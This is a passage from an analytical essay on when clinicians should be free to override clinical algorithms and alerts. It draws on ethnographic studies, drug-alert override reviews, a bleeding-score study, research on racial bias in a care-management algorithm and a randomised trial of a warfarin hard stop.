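Ethnography usually can't establish how often a rule fails or whether patients fare worse because of it. To count the missed cases at Hospital X, kidney specialists would have to review a sample of patients who triggered no alert. To learn which arrangement saved more lives, researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes across many hospitals. Hospitals X and Y differed in their software, staff and experience with improvement projects, so even a clear difference in deaths between them would be hard to attribute to the specialist nurses. The researchers also spent 28 days observing Hospital X and only 9 observing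 Hospital Y, where they relied more on interviews.

Interviews in fieldwork can make overrides look better than they are. A doctor is more likely to tell a researcher about a time she was right to ignore the algorithm than about a time she was wrong. As Meehl and his colleagues pointed out, she may never have found out that she was wrong.

Researchers have described many ways an algorithm can fit badly into the place that uses it. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 22 studies that followed machine-learning tools over time, and grouped 11 kinds of mismatch by the stage of care at which each appears. Sorting them by cause is more useful for deciding what practitioners should be free to do, because an override can address only some of the causes.

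### Facts missing from the data

Overrides work best when the practitioner knows something relevant that the algorithm does not take into account. *Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare* (2022) describes an American tool that lists patients whose heart failure may have become severe. A nurse reviews the list before anyone contacts the patients. The nurse explained that the software might put a patient in the most advanced stage after five hospital stays, even though COVID caused them and the patient had since recovered. Removing that patient from the list corrects the error immediately.

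This override would also satisfy Meehl, since a colleague could confirm from the record why the patient had been in hospital. If the same mistake recurs, the designers could add the reason for each stay to the model. The nurse records the true stage of each patient's disease, and the team uses those records to measure the model's performance. This is a sensible way to learn from disagreements, although the nurse has already seen the model's answer and may sometimes accept it too readily.

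The Dutch dermatologists whom van Voorst interviewed used software that estimates the risk of skin cancer from a photograph of a mole, and they found it harder to explain why they disagreed with it. The software rarely missed a cancer in pilot studies but often raised false alarms. One dermatologist frowned at a high score, enlarged the photograph and said he wanted to see the patient before doing anything else. He couldn't say what had made him doubt the score, and a younger colleague said of such moments that "you just know."

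Meehl would have distrusted a correction based on that feeling. But the dermatologist used it as a reason to examine the mole in person, not to dismiss the alarm, and the examination would give him better information than either he or the software had. A hospital could encourage this without trusting doctors' intuition very much, because a mistaken doubt leads only to an extra appointment. Using the same feeling to cancel an appointment would be more dangerous. Van Voorst did not check the doctors' decisions against later diagnoses, so her study cannot show how often their doubts were right.

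The staff in the Estonian laboratory had much less chance to correct their software. They worked with patterns in large datasets and rarely saw patients. Van Voorst accepts that this makes it unfair to compare the two places. Still, the contrast suggests that permission to override is of little use to someone without independent information about the case.

*Algorithmic ethics and healthcare pluralism* (Maccaro, 2026) draws on four field studies in Benin, West Africa, between 2016 and 2024. Nurses deciding which children with suspected malaria needed urgent care often set aside the decision trees in imported phone apps and considered what the parents told them, the child's earlier illnesses, recent travel and the time of year. Maccaro presents this as sound local judgment, but she does not report how many children were involved or what happened to them. Whether the nurses were right matters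 because a missed case of malaria can kill a child. Travel and season are easy to record, so if they improve the decision, adding them to the app would help inexperienced nurses as well as experts.

Sometimes staff lack information about what to do next. Reinmund and colleagues studied an English programme that used a model to help prevent falls among older people. Staff tried to choose services based on the factors that most influenced the prediction, but found that nobody could change those factors. Age, for example, might strongly predict a fall, but no service can change it. An override would not help here, because the prediction might be correct. Staff needed evidence about which services prevent falls.

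### Staff and equipment that the algorithm assumes

An algorithm may depend on a laboratory, a reliable internet connection or half an hour of a nurse's time. Where these are missing, practitioners can ignore the output but still don't get the help the designers promised.

Maccaro describes clinics in Benin where technicians worked with old or badly calibrated ultrasound machines. When an image was unclear, they sent it to colleagues through a messaging app. Software introduced to classify the images gave inconsistent or misleading answers because the connection kept failing and the designers had trained it on unsuitable data. The clinics eventually abandoned it. A technician could have overridden every wrong answer and been no better off than before the software arrived. The technicians might have benefited from a better machine, a model trained on similar patients and equipment, or a dependable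 way to reach an experienced colleague.

Maccaro argues that outsiders should not treat the absence of algorithms in such places simply as backwardness, because staff have developed skills and networks that imported software can displace. She also says that poor equipment puts patients at risk. She proposes technological subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should stay with the people who best understand the context, with software supporting them. The malaria example fits that principle better than the ultrasound example. The technicians already had authority over the diagnosis but couldn't see the image properly.

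Richer health systems have the same difficulty in a milder form. Reinmund and colleagues cite a study of software that prepared patients' medical histories for doctors. The doctors rarely received the histories because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them, so another delivery method was needed. In another study, staff took poor photographs for an eye-screening tool because the rooms were not dark enough.

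Relying on software can also take away the manual alternative. For *Artificial intelligence as a mode of ordering*, Vallès-Peris and Pareto (2024) interviewed 20 people involved in primary care in Catalonia, Spain, including doctors and managers. One nurse remembered a power cut that stopped all the booked appointments because nobody had a list of patients. Staff couldn't even take blood, since the laboratory would not accept a sample without a printed barcode. A doctor who was completely free to override the software would still have had no way to get a blood result that day.

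The useful choice therefore comes before the software arrives. The trainee doctors in Kigali designed their flowchart around an X-ray that their hospital could read on the first day. Similarly, a hospital that cannot pay for Hospital Y's two nurses might do better with an alert that fires less often, provided the hospital has another way to look for missed cases.

### Alerts at the wrong time

A correct alert can still arrive when the practitioner has no time to think about it. Doctors in the Catalan study had an average of 12 minutes per patient to listen, examine, choose codes for the symptoms and diagnosis, explain the treatment and type the prescription. The software displayed its warnings during these tasks, and one doctor complained that the alerts interfered with the relationship with the patient.

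An override removes the alert from the screen, but the doctor has already spent time reading it. Five alerts that each take 20 seconds to read and dismiss would use up about 14% of a 12-minute visit. Doctors reported up to 30 booked visits a day, and sometimes 40 or 50 once they included emergencies and online consultations. At 12 minutes each, 50 would take ten hours. Doctors with that workload have a strong incentive to dismiss alerts unread. It would be better to show fewer alerts or to show them before the patient comes in.

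The kidney alert had a different timing problem. At Hospital X, the record system sent possible cases around the hospital before anyone had checked them. At Hospital Y, two specialist nurses checked cases first, so ward staff mostly heard about confirmed ones. This probably spared the wards many interruptions, but it meant a delay for patients whose alert came when neither nurse was free. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how quickly the patient needs treatment, and an hour's pause would be much harder to defend for a sepsis alert.

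An algorithm can also prompt people to act too early. Van Voorst describes research by Carboni and colleagues in two Dutch psychiatric clinics that were trying out software to predict which patients would become violent. The nurses were cautious because they did not want to punish someone who had done nothing. The software encouraged acting in advance, so the nurses tried to bring some doubt back into its scores. An override could prevent an injustice, such as restricting a calm patient because of a high score. It would be less useful if the score stayed in her record and made the next shift suspicious of her. In that case, the nurses would also need to be able to correct the record.

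### Professional hierarchy and pay

Some nurses at Duke University's hospital were afraid to bring Sepsis Watch's warnings to doctors. A right to override the algorithm would not have helped these nurses, because they wanted to follow it. The doctor could override it by not acting on a warning.

The tool's developers had expected some problems over authority. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) draws on about 15 hours of observation at the hospital and 20 hours of interviews with clinicians, administrators and technical staff, all before the tool came into use. Doctors feared that such software would reduce their autonomy, and team members advised saying "predictive analytics" to them instead of "machine learning". Doctors also worried that nurses would have to interpret the tool without the right training. One nurse said that numbers "are only as good as the one who's interpreting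 them", and thought the tool would be most useful to newer colleagues.

Nurses had dismissed 63.4% of the alerts from an earlier Duke system for spotting patients who were getting worse. To build trust in the new tool, the developers consulted doctors, nurses and managers from the start and tried not to seem to be telling anyone how to work. Elish also found that people expected Duke's reputation to influence how staff at the smaller hospitals in its network received the tool. Reputation is a poor guide to whether it would work there, and one of the project's leaders said the tool would need further testing before any move to another hospital.

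Elish finished this research before the tool was in use, so it records what people expected, not what the nurses later experienced. Reinmund and colleagues cite later work by Elish and Watkins, who found that a machine-learning tool removed the need for staff to meet face to face when diagnosing sepsis. That may have saved time, but it may also have made the nurses' task harder, since it is easier to ignore a warning from someone who is not in the room.

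A hospital could address this by requiring the doctor to answer the nurse's warning within a fixed time and to record a reason for not treating the patient. It could also authorise nurses to order the first blood tests. Both changes would give the nurse more power to follow the algorithm. Advocates of overriding often overlook this kind of power because they tend to picture a nurse who disagrees with the software.

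Pressure can also come from managers. When a Catalan doctor prescribes a drug that the health department does not recommend, the software suggests an alternative. The doctor can refuse it, perhaps because the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. But the department later compares pharmacy bills with its list of preferred drugs and uses the results in calculating the doctor's annual bonus. According to Vallès-Peris and Pareto, doctors who repeatedly ignore the recommendations lose pay.

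A manager defended the system on grounds of equality, saying that patients should get the same treatment whether they live in the country or the city. This is a serious argument because doctors differ so much when nobody checks them. A bonus based on many prescriptions also leaves room for occasional exceptions. However, it is unfair to doctors with many patients who have unusual needs, and it gives every doctor a small financial reason to follow recommendations she thinks are wrong. Doctors can override the software to give a patient the right drug, but they will still be penalized for it unless the bonus is changed.

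Some practitioners avoided open conflict with the software by quietly working around it. One interviewee said that a doctor might deliberately type a test result into the free-text box instead of the standard form. If the result were in the form, the software would assign a simple diagnosis, which could prevent the doctor from ordering more tests or cost her part of her bonus if she chose a gentler treatment. The workaround lets the doctor use her own judgment but leaves no override log, so nobody learns that the form is causing trouble. It could also be dangerous, because the same software warns doctors about a diabetes drug that can harm patients with severe kidney disease, and it might not give that warning if the kidney result were in a text box it could not analyse.

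### Patients' language, culture and living conditions

A Catalan doctor told Vallès-Peris and Pareto about visiting an elderly woman who was bedridden and close to death, though not in pain. The house was dirty, and her main carer was a daughter with an intellectual disability. The doctor found three or four kittens under the sheet. The protocol indicated hospital admission, but the idea distressed the daughter, and the doctor felt moving the woman might make her death less dignified.

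An override is the right kind of remedy for a case like this, because no designer could write a rule for it in advance. The doctor's intuition may still have been wrong, and another doctor might have thought that the woman needed cleaner surroundings and more skilled care. The account mentions the daughter's feelings but not what the woman herself wanted. Her wishes ought to count for more than either the protocol or the doctor's intuition, and an override protects a patient's interests only if the practitioner asks about them.

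The Catalan system follows the World Health Organization in encouraging breastfeeding for a baby's first six months, and a nurse's bonus rises when she records that a mother is breastfeeding. One nurse in the same study agreed with the advice and gave mothers all the information, but she was uncomfortable pressing those who had decided against it just to improve her own figures. The software let her respect a mother's choice, so she had nothing to override. The problem was that an informed refusal counted as a failure by the nurse. The health department could correct this by rewarding nurses for discussing breastfeeding with mothers, not for the result.

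Living conditions can also change how dangerous an illness is. Community health workers in rural Benin told Maccaro that pregnancy risk scores left out transport, family circumstances and whether anyone could look after the woman. Two women might have the same blood pressure and the same score, but if one lives three hours from a hospital and has no car, she may need to travel well before labour begins. A health worker who knows this can override a low score. But if most women in the district live far from a hospital, adding travel time to the score would protect more of them than relying on each worker to remember it.

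The fieldwork contains much less about language, but a language barrier could make a score wrong. NEWS2 gives 3 points for new confusion. If a nurse and a patient do not share a language, the nurse may not be able to tell whether the patient is confused, and the total could be 3 points too high or too low. She could override the score if she suspected a mistake, but she would be guessing. An interpreter or a relative who knows how the patient normally speaks would solve the problem better.

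Some social facts are risky to put into an algorithm. Reinmund and colleagues cite a public health project in India that wanted to reach people excluded from care because of their caste. The project could not easily identify them without recording caste, but those records would have exposed them to misuse of the data. A local health worker may know who is being left out without entering it in a database. Adding caste as an input, which is the usual advice when the same override recurs, would be harmful here, so the project has a good reason to let the health worker keep departing from the algorithm's list.

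## Whether practitioners' overrides improve on the algorithm

A health worker who departs from an algorithm's list may reach families that the list leaves out, or pass over people who need her more. Whether patients are better off depends on how often such departures are right and how much harm the wrong ones do.

### How often an override has to be right

Suppose an algorithm chooses between two options, such as admitting a patient or sending her home, and picks the right one for 900 patients in every 1,000. Practitioners override it 80 times. With only two options, overriding a wrong output always produces the right decision and overriding a right output always produces a wrong one, so

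right decisions = 900 + overrides of wrong outputs − overrides of right outputs.

The hospital makes 920 right decisions if 50 of the 80 overrides correct the algorithm's errors, and 880 if only 30 do. If practitioners chose the 80 patients at random, about 8 overrides would correct errors, because the algorithm is wrong a tenth of the time, and the total would drop to about 836.

The practitioners who get 30 right are nearly four times better than chance at finding the algorithm's mistakes, but the hospital would still make fewer mistakes if they never overrode it. To improve on the algorithm, they have to be right in more than half of their overrides. This gets harder as the algorithm gets better, because there are fewer errors left to catch. Having more options also makes it harder, because a doctor can correctly reject the recommended drug and then choose another bad one.

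So far, every mistake has counted as equally serious. Now suppose that leaving a sick patient untreated does ten times as much harm as treating someone who doesn't need it. The table compares overriding with always following the algorithm, and counts one needless treatment as 1 point of harm. It assumes that the algorithm is wrong a tenth of the time, both when it recommends treatment and when it doesn't.

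| Overrides that fall on errors | Right decisions | Harm avoided if every override adds treatment | Harm avoided if every override withholds treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 80 | 920 | 470 | −250 |
| 30 of 80 | 880 | 250 | −470 |
| 8 of 80 (chance) | 836 | 8 | −712 |

Doctors who are usually wrong when they override can still do good by adding treatment, and doctors who are usually right can still do harm by withholding it. Overriding is worthwhile when the share of overrides that are right is greater than

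harm from a wrong override ÷ (harm from a wrong override + harm prevented by a right one).

In this example, that is 1/11, or about 9%, for adding treatment and 10/11, or about 91%, for withholding it. This is a reasonable argument for rules like NEWS2's, which leave more room to add care than to withhold it. The ten-to-one ratio is invented, though, and it would be much lower for a treatment that has dangerous side effects or uses a bed someone else needs.

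In the bottom row, missed treatment is so harmful that even random overrides do slightly more good than harm if they add treatment. Since this benefit takes no clinical skill, it means that the algorithm's threshold is too high, and the hospital would do better to lower it for everyone than to rely on doctors to add treatment in some cases.

### Doctors and a bleeding score

When someone arrives at an emergency department with bleeding from the stomach or bowel, a doctor has to decide whether to admit them. The Glasgow-Blatchford score turns nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and whether the patient has liver disease, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) compares doctors' decisions about 3,617 of these patients, at three hospitals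 in one American health system, with the decisions that fixed cut-offs on the score would have produced.

A case counted as serious if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of cases were serious. The right decision was to admit the serious cases and send everyone else home.

| Who gets admitted | Patients admitted | Right decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
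|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors make the right decision for 55% of patients, compared with 79% under a rule of admitting only those who score above 7. But among 1,000 patients, following that rule would mean sending home about 113 serious cases, while the doctors would send home about 4. The rule would avoid about 350 unneeded admissions, but that makes it better only if missing a serious bleed is less than about three times as bad as an unneeded hospital stay, and few doctors or patients would accept that it is.

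Under the guidelines, a rule for these decisions should catch at least 99% of serious cases. By that standard, the only cut-off in the table comparable to the doctors' decisions is admitting everyone who scores above 0, and the doctors sent home slightly more of the patients who could safely go. The definition of a serious case also puts anyone who admits many patients at a disadvantage, because it leaves out the need for a blood transfusion, which the Glasgow-Blatchford score is partly meant to predict. A doctor who correctly admitted someone for a transfusion could therefore be marked wrong.

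The comparison is between doctors alone and a score alone, as in most of the older research on formulas. Nobody had told the doctors to follow the score, so their decisions were not necessarily overrides.

### Testing for knowledge outside the data

Doctors might do no better than an algorithm overall and still notice things it misses. Alur and colleagues test for this by looking at patients whom the algorithm cannot tell apart. Imagine 100 patients who are identical on all nine facts it uses, so it has to treat them the same. Forty of them turn out to be serious cases. Suppose a doctor admits 60 of the 100 and catches 36 of the serious cases. If she had picked 60 at random, she would have caught about 24. She must be using something that isn't in the nine facts, perhaps how pale the patient looks.

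Truly identical patients are rare. In the main part of the data, 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, or about four patients per group, which is too few to tell where a doctor's opinion is most useful. The researchers therefore made larger groups of patients who are nearly impossible for any simple model to tell apart. Formally, they chose a class of models and called a group α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

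|Cov(f(X), Y | X is in the group)| ≤ α.

Here X is the patient's data, Y is 1 for a serious case and 0 otherwise, and α is a small number. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In such a group, the predictions of every model in the class are at most weakly related to the patients' outcomes.

If the doctor's decision Ŷ (1 for admission, 0 for home) still has a clear relationship with the outcome inside a group, it adds something that those models lack. The researchers prove that

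error using the doctor's decision + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α,

where the error is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome. In the example of 100 identical patients, the best an algorithm can do is give everyone a 40% risk, which has an error of 0.24. With the doctor's decision, the prediction becomes 60% for the patients she admits and 10% for those she sends home, and the error falls to 0.18. The covariance is 0.12, so the formula guarantees an improvement of at least 0.058, and the actual improvement is 0.06.

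For the real patients, the class contained every decision tree with up to three successive yes-or-no splits on the nine facts and the score. This produced seven groups. Among 724 patients held back for testing, doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within groups, most usefully in the fourth. So the doctors seemed to know something these models could not learn from the data.

Adding the doctors' decisions to the model made very little difference overall. The error across all patients fell from 0.144 to 0.136, which could easily be chance. One likely reason is that a doctor who admits 86% of her patients reveals little about how worried she is about each one. A more complex model, or one given more than nine facts, might also pick up some of what the doctors noticed.

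The result suggests giving doctors discretion where it helps most. One policy that Alur and colleagues examined would leave only the fourth group to doctors and automate the other 86% of decisions. Per 1,000 patients, it would result in about 136 fewer unneeded admissions than the doctors' decisions, but it would also send home about 10 more serious cases. The researchers warn that the policy may be unsuitable in practice because it identifies only 97.4% of serious cases. The figures may also overstate its performance, since they come from comparing many possible policies on the same 724 patients.

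A more cautious policy would automatically admit patients with a predicted risk of at least 90%, about 8% of the total, and leave the rest to the doctors. It would have changed nothing in this study, because the doctors had already admitted all of those patients. It could still stop a tired doctor from sending such a patient home.

### Overrides of drug alerts

In studies of real overrides of drug alerts, a pharmacist or doctor usually reads the patient's record afterwards and judges whether the override was appropriate, using criteria based on guidelines and clinical experience. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100% and varied a lot with the type of alert.

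| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Risk from poor kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Doctors often have a good reason to dismiss an allergy alert, such as knowing that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. They are justified much less often when they dismiss alerts about older patients. But how often dismissals are justified depends on the quality of the alerts as well as on the doctors' judgment.

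Two of the intensive-care studies in the review came from the same hospital. When it used its own software, which staff had refined for years, 27% of overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate. After it moved to a commercial system, 87.5% were. The increase probably reflects worse alerts rather than better judgment by doctors. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the new system concerned potassium and magnesium, for which the old system had no active alerts, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant.

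*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a review of 382 drug alerts, about half of which doctors had overridden. Only 28 were clinically relevant. Someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been correct about 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant ones. The researchers deliberately chose types of alert that doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher in general.

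A high rate of appropriate overrides is therefore a good reason to fix or remove an alert, but it is weak evidence that doctors can tell good alerts from bad ones. Some alerts have faults that staff could not fix by reading them more carefully. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that relied on the patient's general list of health problems instead of the reason for the admission. A woman with a history of depression could set it off when she came in for a knee operation.

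Low rates of appropriate overrides are more informative about the doctors. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78.2% of the warnings, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of the 289 overrides they checked to be appropriate. Most of the appropriate ones involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in the patient's kidney function. Another doctor could confirm such a change from earlier blood tests, so it would pass Meehl's test for an exception.

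The same study found that 40 of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of theirs, compared with an average of 70% for the rest. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of drug-interaction overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. The software there had already filtered out many unimportant warnings. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

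The reviewers in these studies usually agreed with one another, but they were applying the same written criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria are right. Harm to patients is a better test. Poly and colleagues list five studies that looked for harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In one intensive-care study, possible or definite injuries from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

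Reviewers classed 52 of the 56 injuries in that study as only possibly caused by the drug, because the patient's illness might have caused them instead. The study also compared two kinds of override with each other. The comparison suggests that expert reviewers can recognise a dangerous override, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the same patients if the doctors had obeyed the alert. An alternative drug could have had its own side effects, or left the patient in pain.

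### When the algorithm is wrong about a whole group

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured how much practitioners correct an algorithm that is unfair to some patients. The paper studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used this as a measure of need.

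Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. The program therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

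Doctors had a chance to correct this. The software automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred the rest of the top 45% to their own doctors, who received information from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help. The researchers compared the patients who enrolled with those whom other methods would have chosen.

| How patients are chosen | Black patients among those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
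|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Choosing the sickest patients at each level of the score would have raised the Black share by 8.6 percentage points over a random choice. Actual enrolment raised it by 0.9 points, about a tenth as much. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their statistical test suggests that the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps more worrying, the patients who enrolled had no more chronic illness than a random selection of patients with similar scores would have had (last column).

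The doctors' judgment was at most partly to blame. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and a doctor might sensibly have chosen a patient who would use the help over one with more diagnoses. Each doctor saw only her own patients, so a Black patient's score that was somewhat too low would not have looked obviously wrong. Researchers found the pattern only by comparing nearly 50,000 people.

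The program's designers could do much more to reduce the disparity than doctors could by overriding it, even over years. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the program to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%.

### Why the question is hard to settle

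Suppose a doctor declines the antibiotics that a sepsis alert recommends and her patient recovers. He may never have had an infection, or he may have had one and spent three extra days in hospital because it wasn't treated. Nobody can observe the same patient with and without the antibiotics. If she had given them and he had recovered, she would be equally unsure whether he had needed them.

The bleeding study avoids some of this difficulty. The emergency doctor decided whether to admit the patient, but a specialist usually decided whether the patient needed an urgent procedure, so admission alone did not make a case count as serious. The hospitals could also see whether patients they had sent home came back and were admitted. Alur and colleagues say that their method does not extend to situations where the prediction changes what happens to the patient. Sepsis alerts often do this, because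 a patient who gets antibiotics early may never become ill enough for anyone to tell that the alert was correct.

Even after a patient has been treated, there may be no agreement on which treatment was right. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make decisions about real sepsis cases with advice from a machine-learning model called the AI Clinician. The model sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. Some clinicians ignored the model's advice throughout, and others relied on it for some part of every decision. Many followed one part of a recommendation while changing or delaying another, which the researchers call negotiating.

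When a doctor treating sepsis gives the drug the model recommends but only half the fluid, it is unclear whether she has accepted or overridden its advice. Scoring her departure as an error would assume that the model is right. Some researchers think models like this could greatly reduce deaths from sepsis, but Sivaraman and colleagues point out that those estimates come from past records, not from doctors using the advice at the bedside. They also mention criticism that the model's recommendations often conflict with what clinicians understand about the disease.

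### Different patients and unreliable reasons

Patients whose doctors overrode an alert are hard to compare with patients whose doctors followed it, because doctors don't choose these groups at random. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slower to break the drugs down. Of the 882 alerts that doctors overrode, 845 were for patients who had taken such painkillers before, compared with only 567 of the 1,479 that they accepted.

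Fewer side effects in the first group would not show that overriding was safe, because people who react badly to a painkiller tend to stop taking it, and those still using it tolerate it better. Emergency staff overrode 4% of the alerts, while rheumatologists, who treat painful joint diseases, overrode 57%. Their patients are so different that comparing the results would be weak evidence about either group's judgment.

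The same data contain a modest sign of good judgment, since doctors were somewhat more willing to follow the alert when the danger was greater. They overrode 30% of alerts for patients who broke the drugs down most slowly, and 39% for patients with a milder form of the problem. But doctors could learn how great the danger was by reading the alert, so the difference doesn't show that they knew anything the algorithm didn't.

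The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert may not match what happens next. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 American clinics. The soft-stop alert recommended a specific drug, and doctors could override or postpone it. They overrode 59.6% of the alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would measure the blood pressure again, look at the patient's record or discuss it with the patient.

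Some doctors were randomly assigned to see the alert, while it ran silently for the others. Doctors who saw it made the recommended orders for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for those who did not, and their patients' blood pressure improved more. An override log would still make the alert look like a failure, because many doctors apparently dismissed the window, thought about the advice and then did something similar later in the visit. The timing probably encouraged this, since the alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the record, before she had spoken to the patient.

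Some of the written reasons were informative, such as a previous allergic reaction to the drug. But one doctor typed only "x", and another asked the hospital to remove an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". Acceptance could be misleading too, because in four cases doctors seem to have ordered a drug by mistake. One patient later wrote to ask about a medicine on her list that she had never taken.

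"Will monitor" has a similar problem. It is one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding drug alerts, according to Poly and colleagues, and reviewers may accept it where guidelines advise monitoring. But it only states what the doctor intends to do, so to find out whether the override was safe, someone has to check whether anyone did the blood test.

The blood pressure trial is a good model for testing alerts, but it doesn't show whether the individual overrides were wise. To find that out, a hospital could randomly assign some doctors to an alert they can dismiss with a click and others to a version they can dismiss only if a colleague agrees. It would then compare all the patients in each group, including those whose doctors never disagreed with the alert. That way, it wouldn't have to guess what would have happened to each patient whose doctor overrode the alert if the doctor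 had followed it. The trial would be ethical only where experts are unsure which version is safer.

### When overriding is likely to help

Practitioners should usually be able to dismiss an alert quickly when most alerts of that type are wrong. They don't need exceptional judgment to do better than such alerts, and following them could lead to unnecessary treatment changes for many patients. The hospital should still fix these alerts, because staff who repeatedly dismiss wrong ones may also dismiss a correct one.

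When the algorithm is more accurate, the case for overriding it depends on whether the practitioner has relevant information that it lacks, such as a temporary dip in kidney function or the broken leg in Meehl's example. A general impression of the patient can also be informative, as the bleeding study suggests, but it is a better reason to admit someone for observation than to send a high-risk patient home. If the doctor has only the same few numbers as a well-tested algorithm and weighs them differently, the evidence gives little reason to expect her to do better.

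How often an override needs to be right also depends on whether it adds care or withholds it. A doctor who wants to add a blood test or keep a patient overnight can be wrong fairly often and still do more good than harm, at least when there are beds to spare. But a doctor who wants to withhold a treatment that a reliable algorithm recommends for a dangerous illness needs to be right nearly every time. It would be reasonable to let doctors add care with a click, and to ask them for a checkable reason before they withhold such a treatment.

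Overriding is a poor remedy for errors that affect many patients slightly, like the bias in the cost-based score. No single score looks wrong enough to reject, and a doctor who raised the score of every Black patient she saw would be guessing at a correction that the designers should make. She would help more by reporting her suspicion to someone who can compare thousands of patients.

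## What happens when overrides are blocked, penalised or not used

A doctor who rightly disagrees with an algorithm helps her patient only if she acts on that disagreement. The software may block her, or the hospital may make overriding so unpleasant that she gives up. She may also be free to override but never do it because she trusts the output. Researchers have tested a block in a randomised trial, but most of the evidence about penalties comes from small surveys and interviews.

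### A trial of a near hard stop

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes it much more likely to cause bleeding. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania used to phone clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing so. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a stricter measure their team tried in the hospital's order-entry system, the software staff use to order drugs and tests.

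From August 2006, the team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 junior doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to either the usual phone call or a window that blocked the second drug. The message described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The design was close to a hard stop needing a second person, because a clinician had to ring the pharmacy to get past the block. The one exception was that a clinician could get past it alone by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

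The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%), compared with 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) when an alert would have appeared in the control group. The block had a very large effect on prescribing, but the researchers did not establish how many patients it saved from bleeding.

The block also disrupted treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The alerts in this group involved 52 patients, so one in 13 had their treatment disrupted. The researchers found no infection or clot in the four patients' records that the disruptions could have caused. The university's ethics board still ended the trial early, although it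 had at first questioned whether leaving the control group without the block was ethical.

In Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*, Strom said that the block worked extremely well but "actually hurt people". His claim of harm is stronger than the records support, unless he counted going without a needed drug as a harm in itself. The trial can't show whether the block did more harm than good, because the researchers looked only for delays that the block had probably caused and so had no comparable figure for the control group. Answering that question would also require counting the bleeds in both groups.

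All four problems arose even though clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy. That call should take minutes, but three of the delays lasted a day or more. Perhaps the clinicians took "completely prohibited" as final, or moved on to another patient and forgot that the order had failed. If so, a reminder that the patient still didn't have the drug would have helped more than a quicker override.

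In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* (CPOE is computerised order entry), Strom recommends using such blocks very sparingly. His example of a suitable one would stop doctors from prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to pregnant women. That block would harm hardly any patients. Blocking the combination of warfarin and the antibiotic is less suitable because a few patients urgently need both.

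### Other hard stops

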